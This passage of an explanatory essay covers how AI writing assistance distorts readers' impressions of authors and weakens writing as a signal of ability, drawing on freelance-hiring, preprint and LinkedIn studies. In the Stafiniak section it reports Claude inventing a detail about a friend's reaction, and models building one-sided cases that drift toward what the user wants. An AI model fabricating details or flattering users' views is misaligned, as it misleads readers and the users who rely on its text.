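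This reduced the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. The predictions had average errors of about 6 points for AI paragraphs and 9 for the writers' own, but they were good enough to help on average.

With the remedy, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without it. The chosen paragraphs also lost some of the improvements that writers valued, with the gain in apparent confidence shrinking by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in apparent knowledge by 16.7%.

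Röttger and colleagues suspect that the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate, because readers who see a writer as extreme also tend to see her as confident and clear. The more closely readers associated an attribute with extremity, the more of its distortion the remedy removed. But the software chose paragraphs for their stance alone. A writer may be able to express mild support very clearly, and software that also scored paragraphs for clarity might find such a paragraph more often. Still, if writers mainly want to sound sure of themselves, an accurate paragraph will always disappoint some of them, and companies that sell writing tools will have little reason to offer it.

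### Money and opinions

Readers risk nothing by rating an author, so the fourth study tested whether they would risk money on their impressions. In each round of a trust game, a reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of the money to give to the paragraph's author. The researchers told her that the author would receive three times what she gave and could return any amount of it. A reader who expects a fair return should give more. In fact, no author decided anything, and every reader got back 1.5 times what she had given.

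The paragraphs came from 400 pairs in the main study, all involving text the models had written from bullet points. Half were the pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most, and half were those in which it had changed them least. The 802 readers gave more to authors who had used AI, mainly in the pairs where it had changed impressions most.

The fifth study used the same pairs to measure persuasion. Nearly 8,000 readers gave their opinion on an issue before and after reading a paragraph about it. As a comparison, each also read a paragraph on an irrelevant topic, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers further towards the writer's position than the human ones did, again mainly in the highly distorted pairs.

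Distortion does not necessarily cause trust and persuasion. A model changes readers' impressions most when there is most to improve, so the highly distorted pairs probably include many of the weakest human paragraphs. Readers may have given those authors less because the argument was thin or hard to follow. But readers in the trust game did treat the same person differently depending on which of her two paragraphs they saw. She was equally trustworthy in both cases, so readers were wrong about her at least once.

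### Outside UK politics

All the writers and readers in these studies lived in the UK, and all the paragraphs were about politics, a subject where readers look for signs of the writer's views. The readers also didn't know the writers and had only one paragraph to judge by. People who work with the colleague have heard her in meetings, so a single post that sounds unusually certain may not change their opinion of her much.

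*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect on average for professional posts. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, revise six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, using four different instructions for each post. Then 214 people rated some of the posts, which were not labeled as original or revised. On a five-point scale, the revised posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness, and a true difference of more than about 0.13 points is unlikely.

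This contradicts the UK studies less directly than it seems to. The models worked from complete posts, the condition with the least distortion in the UK, and people had already thought these posts good enough to publish. The trustworthiness score averaged answers about the author's knowledge, consideration for readers and honesty, so it could miss a change in how confident or well educated she seemed.

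Posts also scored about 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and about 0.24 points higher for transparency when the models were told to add a new idea than when they were told only to refine the post. Readers had no way of knowing that the idea wasn't the author's. Only Claude's versions with an added idea scored clearly higher than the original human posts on both measures.

The stakes in the UK studies were low. A writer who would have to defend her paragraph to an employer or a constituent might edit more than 23% of the time, but we can only guess. Experience of the task doesn't guarantee more editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited scientific abstracts without knowing their source changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human ones, and were more confident in their edits. The experiment by Baumler and colleagues included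 wedding vows and apologies, but participants invented the details to protect their privacy, so it doesn't show what people do when the result matters to them.

The main UK study used three models from 2025, and newer ones may distort in other ways. But all three distorted in much the same way, and writers liked the result, so there is no strong reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

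### Distortion or hidden competence?

A retired nurse might know a great deal about hospital funding but write so awkwardly that her own paragraph makes her seem poorly informed. If she gave her reasons to a model and it wrote the paragraph, readers would think she knows the subject well. This is a perception distortion by the definition at the start of this section, even though it gives readers a more accurate idea of what she knows. The definition compares the two impressions only with each other, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

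van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, make a similar distinction for job applications. On what they call the "signaling view", employers treat good writing as evidence of ability, so helping weak writers should mislead them. On the "clarity view", good writing makes it easier for employers to see what an applicant can do. Both views predict that writing help will get more people hired, but only the signaling view predicts that employers will later be disappointed.

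In 2021 the three economists randomly offered writing software to half of 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market. Those with the offer were 8% more likely to be hired. Employers later gave them private ratings averaging 8.84 out of 10, compared with 8.835 for the others, so employers showed no sign of disappointment. But the software only suggested corrections and improvements to a profile the jobseeker had written, which is close to the top of the ladder of AI help. It wasn't a language model, and readers can infer little from this result about a model that supplies the reasons as well.

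The UK experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI mostly reveals hidden competence. Readers' impressions changed most when the model had only the number 80, and so had no information about what the writer understood. She might know everything in the resulting paragraph, but the paragraph is no evidence that she does. Hidden competence is a more plausible explanation when the model had her bullet points, and more plausible still when it had her whole paragraph.

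Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' judgements with the writers' own answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI help made the judgements less accurate. This is the best evidence that AI makes readers' impressions worse, not just different. It is more convincing for writers' confidence, which they can report about as well as anyone could, than for their knowledge, which people often overrate or underrate in themselves.

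*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result using texts by people whose age, gender, political affiliation or questionnaire results the researchers already knew. They trained software to predict these traits from the original texts, then tested it on versions that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro had polished or rewritten. The software's accuracy score fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average, though it still did better than chance.

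After the texts were rewritten, the software also more often mistook authors for men or Democrats, and judged them to be older and less empathetic than they were. The models are fairly old, and human readers may judge differently from software. The software had also learned only from unassisted writing, so its accuracy may have dropped partly because it hadn't yet adapted to AI-assisted text. Human readers who learned to judge authors before AI assistance was common are in a similar position.

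To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to find out what the writers are like without relying on either text. For knowledge, they could give writers a short test on the issue without a model, and see whether readers' estimates from the AI-assisted paragraph or from the writer's own paragraph better predicted the scores. For trustworthiness, they could run the trust game with real authors who decide how much to return. For skill at work, they could follow applicants after they are hired, as van Inwegen and colleagues did, but with a current language model and different amounts of input from the applicant. The answer may well differ between attributes. For example, a model could give readers a better idea of what the nurse knows about hospital funding but make her sound far calmer about it than she is.

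## Is good prose still evidence of ability and careful thought?

Employers rarely test what applicants know before deciding whom to interview, so they often treat a good application as a costly signal of ability. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the economic model of such signals to explain how employers can learn anything from characteristics that applicants can change. Its main example is education, but the reasoning also applies to writing.

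### When only able writers make the effort

Suppose that half the freelancers on a website are able and would do work worth $200 to an employer, while the other half would do work worth $100. (These numbers are made up.) The employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A freelancer can send a stock letter, which takes no effort, or a letter tailored to the job. Tailoring takes an able freelancer time and effort worth $40, because she quickly sees what the job involves. It takes a less able one time and effort worth $120, because he has to puzzle out the job description first.

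The employer believes that tailored letters come from able people, so she pays $200 to anyone who sends one and $100 to anyone who doesn't. The extra $100 is worth $40 of effort to the able freelancer but not $120 of effort to the less able one, who sends the stock letter. The employer then finds that her belief was right, and nobody has a reason to act differently, a situation Spence calls an equilibrium.

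If *b* is the extra pay for a tailored letter and *c* is the cost of writing one, the letters separate the two groups when:

c(able) < b < c(less able)

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more productive people. Otherwise, everyone would face the same choice and make it the same way. The extra pay must also be enough to make the signal worthwhile for more productive people but not for less productive ones.

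Now suppose that a language model can tailor a letter in seconds, which lowers the cost to $1 for able freelancers and $2 for the others. Able freelancers still pay less, but both costs are far below $100, so everybody sends a tailored letter. The employer soon discovers that their work is worth only $150 on average, so she cuts their pay to that amount. The letters may be better than before, but she can no longer tell from them who is able.

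She could ask for a more thorough letter. If the model had only halved the original costs, to $20 and $60, asking for twice the thoroughness might bring them back to $40 and $120, and the signal would work again. This fails when the model makes the extra thoroughness almost free too.

Able freelancers used to keep $160 after the cost of tailoring and now keep $149, while less able freelancers used to keep $100 and now keep $148. If the employer has work for everyone, the change mostly shifts money from able freelancers to less able ones and saves some effort. It does more harm if she can hire only one person, because half the time she will now get someone whose work is worth $100.

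Spence also notes that something can signal one ability and not another, because only one of them may make the signal easier to produce. The effort the colleague put into her 400 words can therefore be a sign of interest, but it shows little about whether she believes her recommendation, since an insincere one may be no harder to write than a sincere one.

### Freelance applications before and after ChatGPT

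Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this account on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. They used 2.7 million proposals for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the price.

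To measure tailoring, the researchers had Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, compare each proposal with the job post and give it 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details, avoided boilerplate and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The researchers counted the five job-specific questions double, but gave no points for them if the freelancer had sent an almost identical proposal elsewhere. On a small sample that people also graded, the model agreed with a human grader at least as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

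Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by about $26, in a sample where prices ranged from $30 to $250. When Galdin and Silbert separated the job-specific questions from the general ones, they found that employers valued points on the job-specific questions highly, but points on the general ones had no detectable effect. So these employers were probably looking for signs that the applicant had read the post and thought about it, rather than for good prose as such.

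Freelancers put in little effort, applying on average less than a minute and a half after opening the job post. But the same freelancer wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long anyone had spent, but tailoring gave them a rough idea.

By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth about $15. The website had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

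Tailoring had also stopped predicting how well the job would go. Before ChatGPT, freelancers whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the 2024 data there was no relationship. This sample was smaller, with 1,659 hired freelancers, but large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. The time a freelancer had spent on the proposal still predicted success nearly as well as before, but employers could no longer estimate it from the text.

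In the made-up example, everyone ends up sending the same kind of letter, but on Freelancer.com the proposals became more varied because only some people used AI. Employers could still have picked out the most tailored proposals, but doing so no longer helped them much.

These comparisons span a period when other things also changed. For instance, the number of applications per job more than doubled, and employers may have started posting different kinds of work. But the timing points to language models, because the effect of tailoring on hiring began to fall after ChatGPT's release and fell further when the website introduced its own tool.

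### What a market without the signal might look like

Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe how the loss of the signal changed the ability of the freelancers whom employers hired, so they simulated it. They built a model of the market using only data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals. The simulated employers had to choose freelancers by price and a few facts, such as country and reputation on the site.

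These employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and the other visible facts were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Price competition also hurt the most able freelancers, who tended to have slightly higher costs and couldn't bid as low. Freelancers with both high ability and high costs were 24% less likely to get work than before.

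Freelancers bore most of the loss. Employers as a group were hardly affected, because they got weaker work on average but the winning price also fell by about 5%.

No one has observed these changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert also estimated "ability" in the simulation from the prices freelancers asked and the time they spent on proposals, not from a test of their skills. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring a little over half as much as before. The 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of what would happen if proposals became worthless as signals and nothing replaced them.

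### Employers turn to work histories

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool. Only freelancers with the more expensive memberships could use it, so the researchers could compare how letters changed for people with and without access. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's vocabulary overlapped with the job post's, giving more weight to unusual words.

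Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, including the many letters that people with access wrote without it. The estimated effect of using the tool was about 1.3 standard deviations. Both estimates assume that the effects of GPT-4, released a month earlier, had settled by then. Freelancers who already tailored their letters well gained less from access, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak letters.

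Employers on the site can start a private chat with an applicant, which Cui and colleagues treat as a callback. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired for this kind of work discounted tailoring more than inexperienced employers did. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring very differently from Galdin and Silbert, so a flaw in Llama's grading can't explain both studies' results.

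Employers also gave less credit for letters written without the website's tool. The link with callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT. But an applicant who had read the post closely and written every word herself would presumably have lost credit too, because employers couldn't tell that she had.

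Employers turned instead to applicants' work histories. The link between callbacks and the website's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. This is sensible for employers, since a model can write a good letter for an applicant who has no satisfied clients, but it makes it harder for able newcomers to get started. First-time job seekers and college applicants may have no comparable record to show.

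Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. This is mostly compatible with the simulation, in which the overall hiring rate fell by less than one percentage point. The simulated fall in prices did not appear, perhaps because real employers responded by giving more weight to reputation. But the study followed the market for only about five months after the tool arrived and had no separate measure of ability, so it can't show whether employers were hiring less able people.

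Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the letters they drafted with the tool within a minute of clicking the button. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, her chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44%. Editing may have improved the letters, or freelancers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

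### When AI makes experts easier to recognise

Cheaper writing doesn't have to make applications less informative, because the result depends on who benefits most from the model. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of an application as:

s = a + e + G·g + noise

Here *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, and *g* is how much AI improves this person's application. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The most important factor is whether *g* tends to be larger for experts or for novices. Suppose experts' applications score 6 without AI and novices' score 4. If AI adds one point for experts and three for novices, both score 7 and the evaluator can't tell them apart. If it adds three for experts and one for novices, they score 9 and 5, which doubles the gap.

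In 2023 the researchers had 343 people write pitches for jobs or start-up ideas. Each person wrote in one field where they had experience and another where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with the option to rewrite using it. About 800 evaluators with hiring or investing experience, who knew whether a pitch had been written with ChatGPT, estimated how likely each author was to have relevant experience.

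The evaluators rated pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, but their errors in judging the authors' expertise were 4% to 9% larger. They gave the average author a 45% chance of being an expert with or without ChatGPT, but with it they were worse at telling which authors were experts. They would also have paid about $39 for further evidence such as a background check, compared with $37 without ChatGPT. The loss of accuracy was small and depends on the measure. The 4% to 9% comes from the evaluators' uncertainty and from errors on a logarithmic scale, while the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance.

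The result was the opposite for authors from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the novices, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues had thought this might happen, because people who have worked in a field for years know its English terms and can use them to guide the model, even if their general English is weak. The retired nurse who knows hospital funding but writes awkwardly would be in much the same position.

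So the same software can hide ability in one group and reveal it in another. It can also improve a text without affecting the reader's decision. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standardised parts of the letter that matter less to recruiters. This fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers gave no detectable weight to general polish even before ChatGPT.

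### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists don't have time to check the methods and data of every paper, so they have used the quality of the writing as a shortcut. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shortcut still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify LLM-assisted papers, they compared the words in each abstract with the words in abstracts from before ChatGPT and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts.

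They measured the writing's complexity with a standard readability formula that treats longer sentences and more syllables per word as more complex. Their stand-in for quality was whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern held in all three archives the researchers used, which together cover the natural sciences, economics, law and other fields. It also held for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024, where the researchers measured quality by reviewers' scores.

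The ICLR result is important because it uses reviewers' scores, which avoid a weakness in the publication measure. Papers from 2023 had at most 18 months to get through peer review, so a good paper in a slow field would count as a failure. Kusumegi and colleagues also found the reversal when they measured complexity in other ways. The pattern is therefore fairly secure, at least for the models of 2023 and early 2024.

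Their conclusion that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research is less secure, because complexity may mean something different in the two groups of papers. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, so the very complex ones may be those the model rewrote most heavily. Authors who left the most to the model may have been careless in other ways, or reviewers may have recognised the style and disliked it. The detection method also tends to miss authors who edit a model's text thoroughly, so the results don't show much about them.

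Complex prose isn't the same as good prose. If an editor split a paper's long sentences and replaced its long words with short ones, its complexity score would fall, and readers would probably prefer the result. The study shows that one crude sign of quality has reversed, but it didn't measure whether clear explanation or careful argument has become less informative.

The reversal also doesn't mean that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that a model's help isn't simply a marker of lower quality. But the articles all came from PubMed, a database of mostly published medical research, so many of the weakest papers were presumably never included.

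Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, after they started using a model. Editors therefore have more to read and a less reliable way of choosing what to read first. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and universities, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories. That would disadvantage scientists from less famous universities, including many of the non-native English speakers who benefit most from models' help with writing.

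### Clear prose and clear thought

Justis Mills, an editor who works with authors on LessWrong, made a related argument about essays in March 2026. Someone who writes about an idea she doesn't understand well produces a confusing draft, and rewording it won't help until she has worked out what she means. Readers could therefore take clear prose as evidence of clear thinking. But a model can turn a vague idea into tidy paragraphs without the author working out what she means. It will also add citations and caveats on request, so she may appear to have researched the subject and considered objections when she has done neither.

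In Spence's terms, clear prose used to be very expensive for someone with a muddled idea. She could spend all evening on the sentences and still not get there, unless she fixed the idea or hired a ghostwriter. Mills doesn't object to using a model to check a draft or find sources, but thinks that an author whose ideas have become clear should write the text herself. (Mills also holds that attentive readers recognise AI prose and stop reading, which is a separate claim.)

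*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply co-written with Claude, argues that the link between good writing and good thinking was always weak, since academic philosophy has plenty of elegantly written confusion and plenty of original ideas in nearly unreadable prose. Stafiniak writes about philosophy of mind alongside a full-time job, and talks each article through with Claude for several hours. The reply also takes up a point from a reader of Mills's post, that knowing a subject deeply can make it harder to explain in a linear order, and adds that Claude is good at finding such an order.

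All of this is plausible, but even a weak link between clear prose and worthwhile content can help someone with too much to read. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 20 of every 100 essays are worth reading. Sixteen of those 20 are clearly written, and so are 24 of the other 80. If a reader opens only the 40 clear essays, 16 of them, or 40%, will be worth reading, twice the rate she would get by choosing at random. If models make all 100 essays clear, choosing the clear ones no longer helps her, and the rate falls back to 20%.

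Stafiniak wants readers to judge the ideas directly. For a philosophical theory, they can ask whether it explains what it should, deals with the existing literature, makes predictions and is consistent. Stafiniak admits that this takes longer. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who has already decided to spend an hour on an essay about consciousness, but not of an employer with 60 applications or anyone still deciding which essay to open. Schwitzgebel's point about evidence that an argument is worth assessing applies here too.

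The essay also makes a concession that weakens this advice. Stafiniak and Claude think Mills's criticism was right for the models of 2023 but misses a more serious problem with current ones. When given a thesis, a current model polishes it and also builds a whole case for it, with supporting arguments, citations and implications that fit together, and the case drifts towards what the user would like to be true. This can happen even to people who thought carefully before they started, and Stafiniak and Claude write of themselves, "We don't claim to have solved it."

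Suppose the colleague asks a model to develop her case for the new supplier. The model uses the lower of two plausible estimates for the cost of the move, treats the 400 duplicates as a chance to clean up the records, and cites a company that switched without trouble. Each choice is reasonable, but they all favour moving. A reader who checks whether the analysis is consistent and cites relevant cases will be satisfied, because the model is good at both. To see that the analysis is one-sided, the reader would have to look outside the text, for example by asking the engineers about the cost or searching for companies whose move went badly.

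Two of the four tests that Stafiniak recommends, consistency and use of the literature, are among the easiest for a model to pass. Consistency used to be hard to fake, because it is difficult to argue at length for a false conclusion without contradicting yourself somewhere. Stafiniak also observed, from writing with a model, that the model drifts towards the writer's opinion, though the essay doesn't measure this. In the experiments with biased assistants, the writers moved towards the model's opinion instead. Both could happen in the same conversation, and neither would be easy for the author to notice.

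Stafiniak's most practical argument is that many people who write essays with a model would otherwise write none. The ideas on the blog had existed for years as notes, and would have remained notes because a full-time job left too little time to turn them into publishable prose. This is a good reason for an author to use a model, but readers benefit only if the extra essays are worth the trouble of finding, and people who had no such notes can use the same software to produce essays. The argument is strongest for people like the experts from non-English-speaking countries whom Cowgill and colleagues describe, who know something useful and whose main obstacle is the writing.

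The essay also acknowledges that its prose shows little of what its author believes. Some of the arguments, examples and citations on the blog come from Claude, and Stafiniak keeps them because they are interesting, without claiming that he would have written the same thing. The essay compares his role to a curator's. It still maintains that thinking and writing sentences are separable, but a postscript acknowledges a drawback. Readers work out what an author is committed to from how firmly she states each claim, and naming Claude as co-author doesn't restore that information. Stafiniak proposes to say more often which claims he would defend if challenged and which he is only trying out.

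That postscript begins with a friend who, according to the text, asked "after reading a draft" who takes responsibility for the sentences. Stafiniak added a bracketed note saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend hadn't seen the article. The invented detail fits the story, and without the note, a reader judging the essay on its merits would have had no reason to doubt it.

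## What does a LinkedIn post show about its author's interest and expertise?

On LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, people post about their work under their own names, and colleagues, customers and future employers can read it. Most of these readers can't check what an author says about her field, so they judge her partly by how she writes about it. They have less evidence than employers on Freelancer.com, because they often see only one post by a stranger and never give her work that would show whether they judged her correctly.

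Suppose the colleague writes a public version of her analysis for LinkedIn, about what she learned from moving customer records.

### What posts and comments used to show

A few years ago, a reader could have assumed that she had spent some time on the subject, since even a mediocre post took a while to write. If she mentioned that duplicates had caused more trouble than the transfer itself, that suggested she was familiar with such moves. She was also evidently willing to let people who knew the subject judge her, because her manager and the engineers could read the post and a silly mistake would embarrass her.

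A LinkedIn post was never very strong evidence of its author's interest or expertise. Sifted's *Founders, don’t sloppify your personal brand with AI* describes the pressure on founders to post, because posting can help them hire, attract investors and sell. A founder who writes about leadership every week may therefore be more interested in attracting investors than in leadership. Some founders also pay human ghostwriters. A comment showed less about expertise than a post did, but it suggested that its author had read the post and thought of something to say.

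How much of this survives depends on what the model did:

| Help from a model | Time spent on the subject | Familiarity with it | Willingness to be judged on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading or light editing | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Cleaning up dictation | Mostly survives | Survives if the details are hers | Survives if she read the result |
| Rewriting a full draft | Partly survives | Survives for details from her draft | Survives if she read the result |
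| Expanding bullet points | Mostly lost | Survives only for the bullet points | Survives if she read the result |
| Generating from a one-line prompt | Lost | Lost | Weak, since she may not have read it |
| Automated posting or commenting | Lost | Lost | Lost, since she may never have seen the words |

Of the things a LinkedIn post can show about its author, her willingness to be judged holds up best when a model writes the text, because her name is still on it. But readers can infer less from that willingness than they once could. Someone who knows little about databases can't recognise a mistake in a model's draft about them, so she doesn't know what she is risking. And if half her colleagues post similar text, a bland post will hardly embarrass her.

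Readers usually don't know which row of the table applies to a post, so without other evidence they have to judge by how common each kind of help is.

### How many posts a model wrote

Pangram, the company behind the detector that Pew used on the wider web, launched a browser extension in April 2026 that checks social media posts as people scroll past them. In July the company published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts seen by users who had agreed to share their results. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives the fullest account of it. Pangram counted each post once and left out anything under 50 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully generated:

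| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

LinkedIn supplied about a third of the items Pangram scanned and 62% of those it flagged. Since Pangram flagged 13.8% of all items, it must have flagged about a quarter of those from LinkedIn. That is lower than either figure in the table, probably because the total includes comments, which were less often machine-written than posts.

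These figures exclude text that a person and a model wrote together, so the share of LinkedIn posts written with some help from a model is presumably higher. On X, for example, Pangram classified 23.9% of articles as fully generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted.

The people in the sample chose to install a detector and share their results. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive Max Spero argues that this makes the figures a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block or mute those who post AI text. This is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text, which would push the figures up. These data don't show which effect is larger.

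Pangram also sells AI detection, so it benefits when people think machine-written text is common. The company reports a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, false positives would account for about one percentage point of the 41%, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

GPTZero, a competing detection company, found a similar share. It flagged 42% of the LinkedIn posts seen by users of its extension in July, up from about 30% in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). Similar results from two detectors make it less likely that a flaw in one of them explains the high share, though both samples come from people who installed a detector. A third company, Originality.ai, had classified 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI" in January, but its 3,368 posts came from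 only 99 influential profiles.

*More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the share of social media posts GPTZero flagged as AI-generated rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% in July. But the first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the second adds Facebook and YouTube, so some of the rise may come from the added platforms.

Pangram concludes that people are "overwhelmingly willing" to let AI speak for them in professional settings under their real names, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong, since most of the LinkedIn posts it scanned weren't fully generated. Still, LinkedIn had far more AI-generated text than Reddit, where many people are anonymous. We would expect the opposite if fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues kept people from posting a model's text. The temptation to use AI is also greater on LinkedIn, because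 posts there can help a career and LinkedIn put an AI writing tool in the box where people compose them.

A high share of machine-written posts doesn't mean that a similar share of authors lack expertise. If an engineer gives a model two pages of notes on a failed migration, the resulting post could be counted in the 41% alongside one from someone who typed "write a post about data migration". People who generate their posts can also post more often, so they may be a smaller share of authors than of posts. But the engineer with the notes may still lose readers. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open posts his detection tool flags.

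### LinkedIn changes course

LinkedIn encouraged this kind of writing before it began to discourage it. According to Stuff, LinkedIn's AI features for paying members date back to 2023. In March of that year, LinkedIn also launched "collaborative articles" and invited members to add their professional knowledge to them. Members could earn a "top voice" badge for their answers, but Fortune (2024) reports that many answers looked AI-written. So someone who had pasted in a chatbot's reply could earn a badge that LinkedIn presented as a sign of expertise.

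In May 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would show generic posts to fewer people. The Next Web reports that the company still welcomed AI-assisted posts if they contained original ideas or encouraged meaningful conversation. A LinkedIn executive quoted in InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?* had earlier taken a similar position, saying that AI could help people get past a blank page but that members' "original thoughts and ideas" were what mattered.

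Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, which draws on an interview with LinkedIn's executive editor Laura Lorenzetti, describes how LinkedIn trains software to identify generic posts. Editors label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people reviewing each one, and the software is trained on these examples. A post that the software classifies as generic stays up, but often reaches only the author's direct contacts.

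LinkedIn said that in early tests the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The Next Web points out that the company gave no figures for false positives, which greatly affect how many of the flagged posts are actually generic. If 200 of every 1,000 posts are generic, the system would catch 188 of them at that rate. If it also flagged 1% of the 800 original posts, or 8 posts, about 4% of all flagged posts would be original. If it flagged 10% of them, or 80 posts, that share would be about 30%.

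The system also learns from editors' judgments of what is generic, which differ from judgments of who knows the subject. A new graduate's sincere post about her first month at work could easily be generic. A model can write a post with many unusual details about a database failure that never happened, and the editors who label it may have no way to check whether it is true.

LinkedIn still offered its own AI writing tool when it announced this. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* notes the big "rewrite with AI" button in the box for composing posts. According to PPC Land, Pangram's detector classified a LinkedIn executive's announcement about demoting AI posts as AI-generated. If the detector was right, the announcement still complied with LinkedIn's policy, as long as the ideas were the executive's.

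On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the menu on each post. AI slop is low-effort machine-written content that looks polished but has little substance. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, as saying that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", and that the reports would help LinkedIn tune its models. LinkedIn also announced that it was replacing its writing tool, by then called "enhance your post", with one that proofreads without changing the author's voice. The new tool is the most useful of the changes for readers, because proofreading preserves nearly all of a post's evidence about its author. It doesn't affect posts that people write in ChatGPT or Claude and paste in.

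According to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks*, the button mainly changes what the person who clicks it sees, though many similar reports can reduce a post's audience. A report of spam or abuse works differently. LinkedIn planned to notify authors who receive many of these “AI slop” reports. Kitson (2026), in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, adds that the company hasn't disclosed exactly how the reports take effect.

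In August Srinivasan reported that more than a million people had clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in its first two weeks. He also claimed that views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*).

LinkedIn's 40% figure shows that it can reduce the audience of posts it chooses to demote. Because LinkedIn decides what counts as slop, the figure can't show whether it demoted the right posts or how many knowledgeable authors lost readers by mistake. The share of posts that GPTZero classed as machine-written across all five platforms stayed between 18% and 19% after July, so there was no general fall in such posts. This is compatible with LinkedIn's figure, because GPTZero also counts posts that LinkedIn considers worthwhile, and the combined share could hide a fall on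 LinkedIn.

### Automated comments

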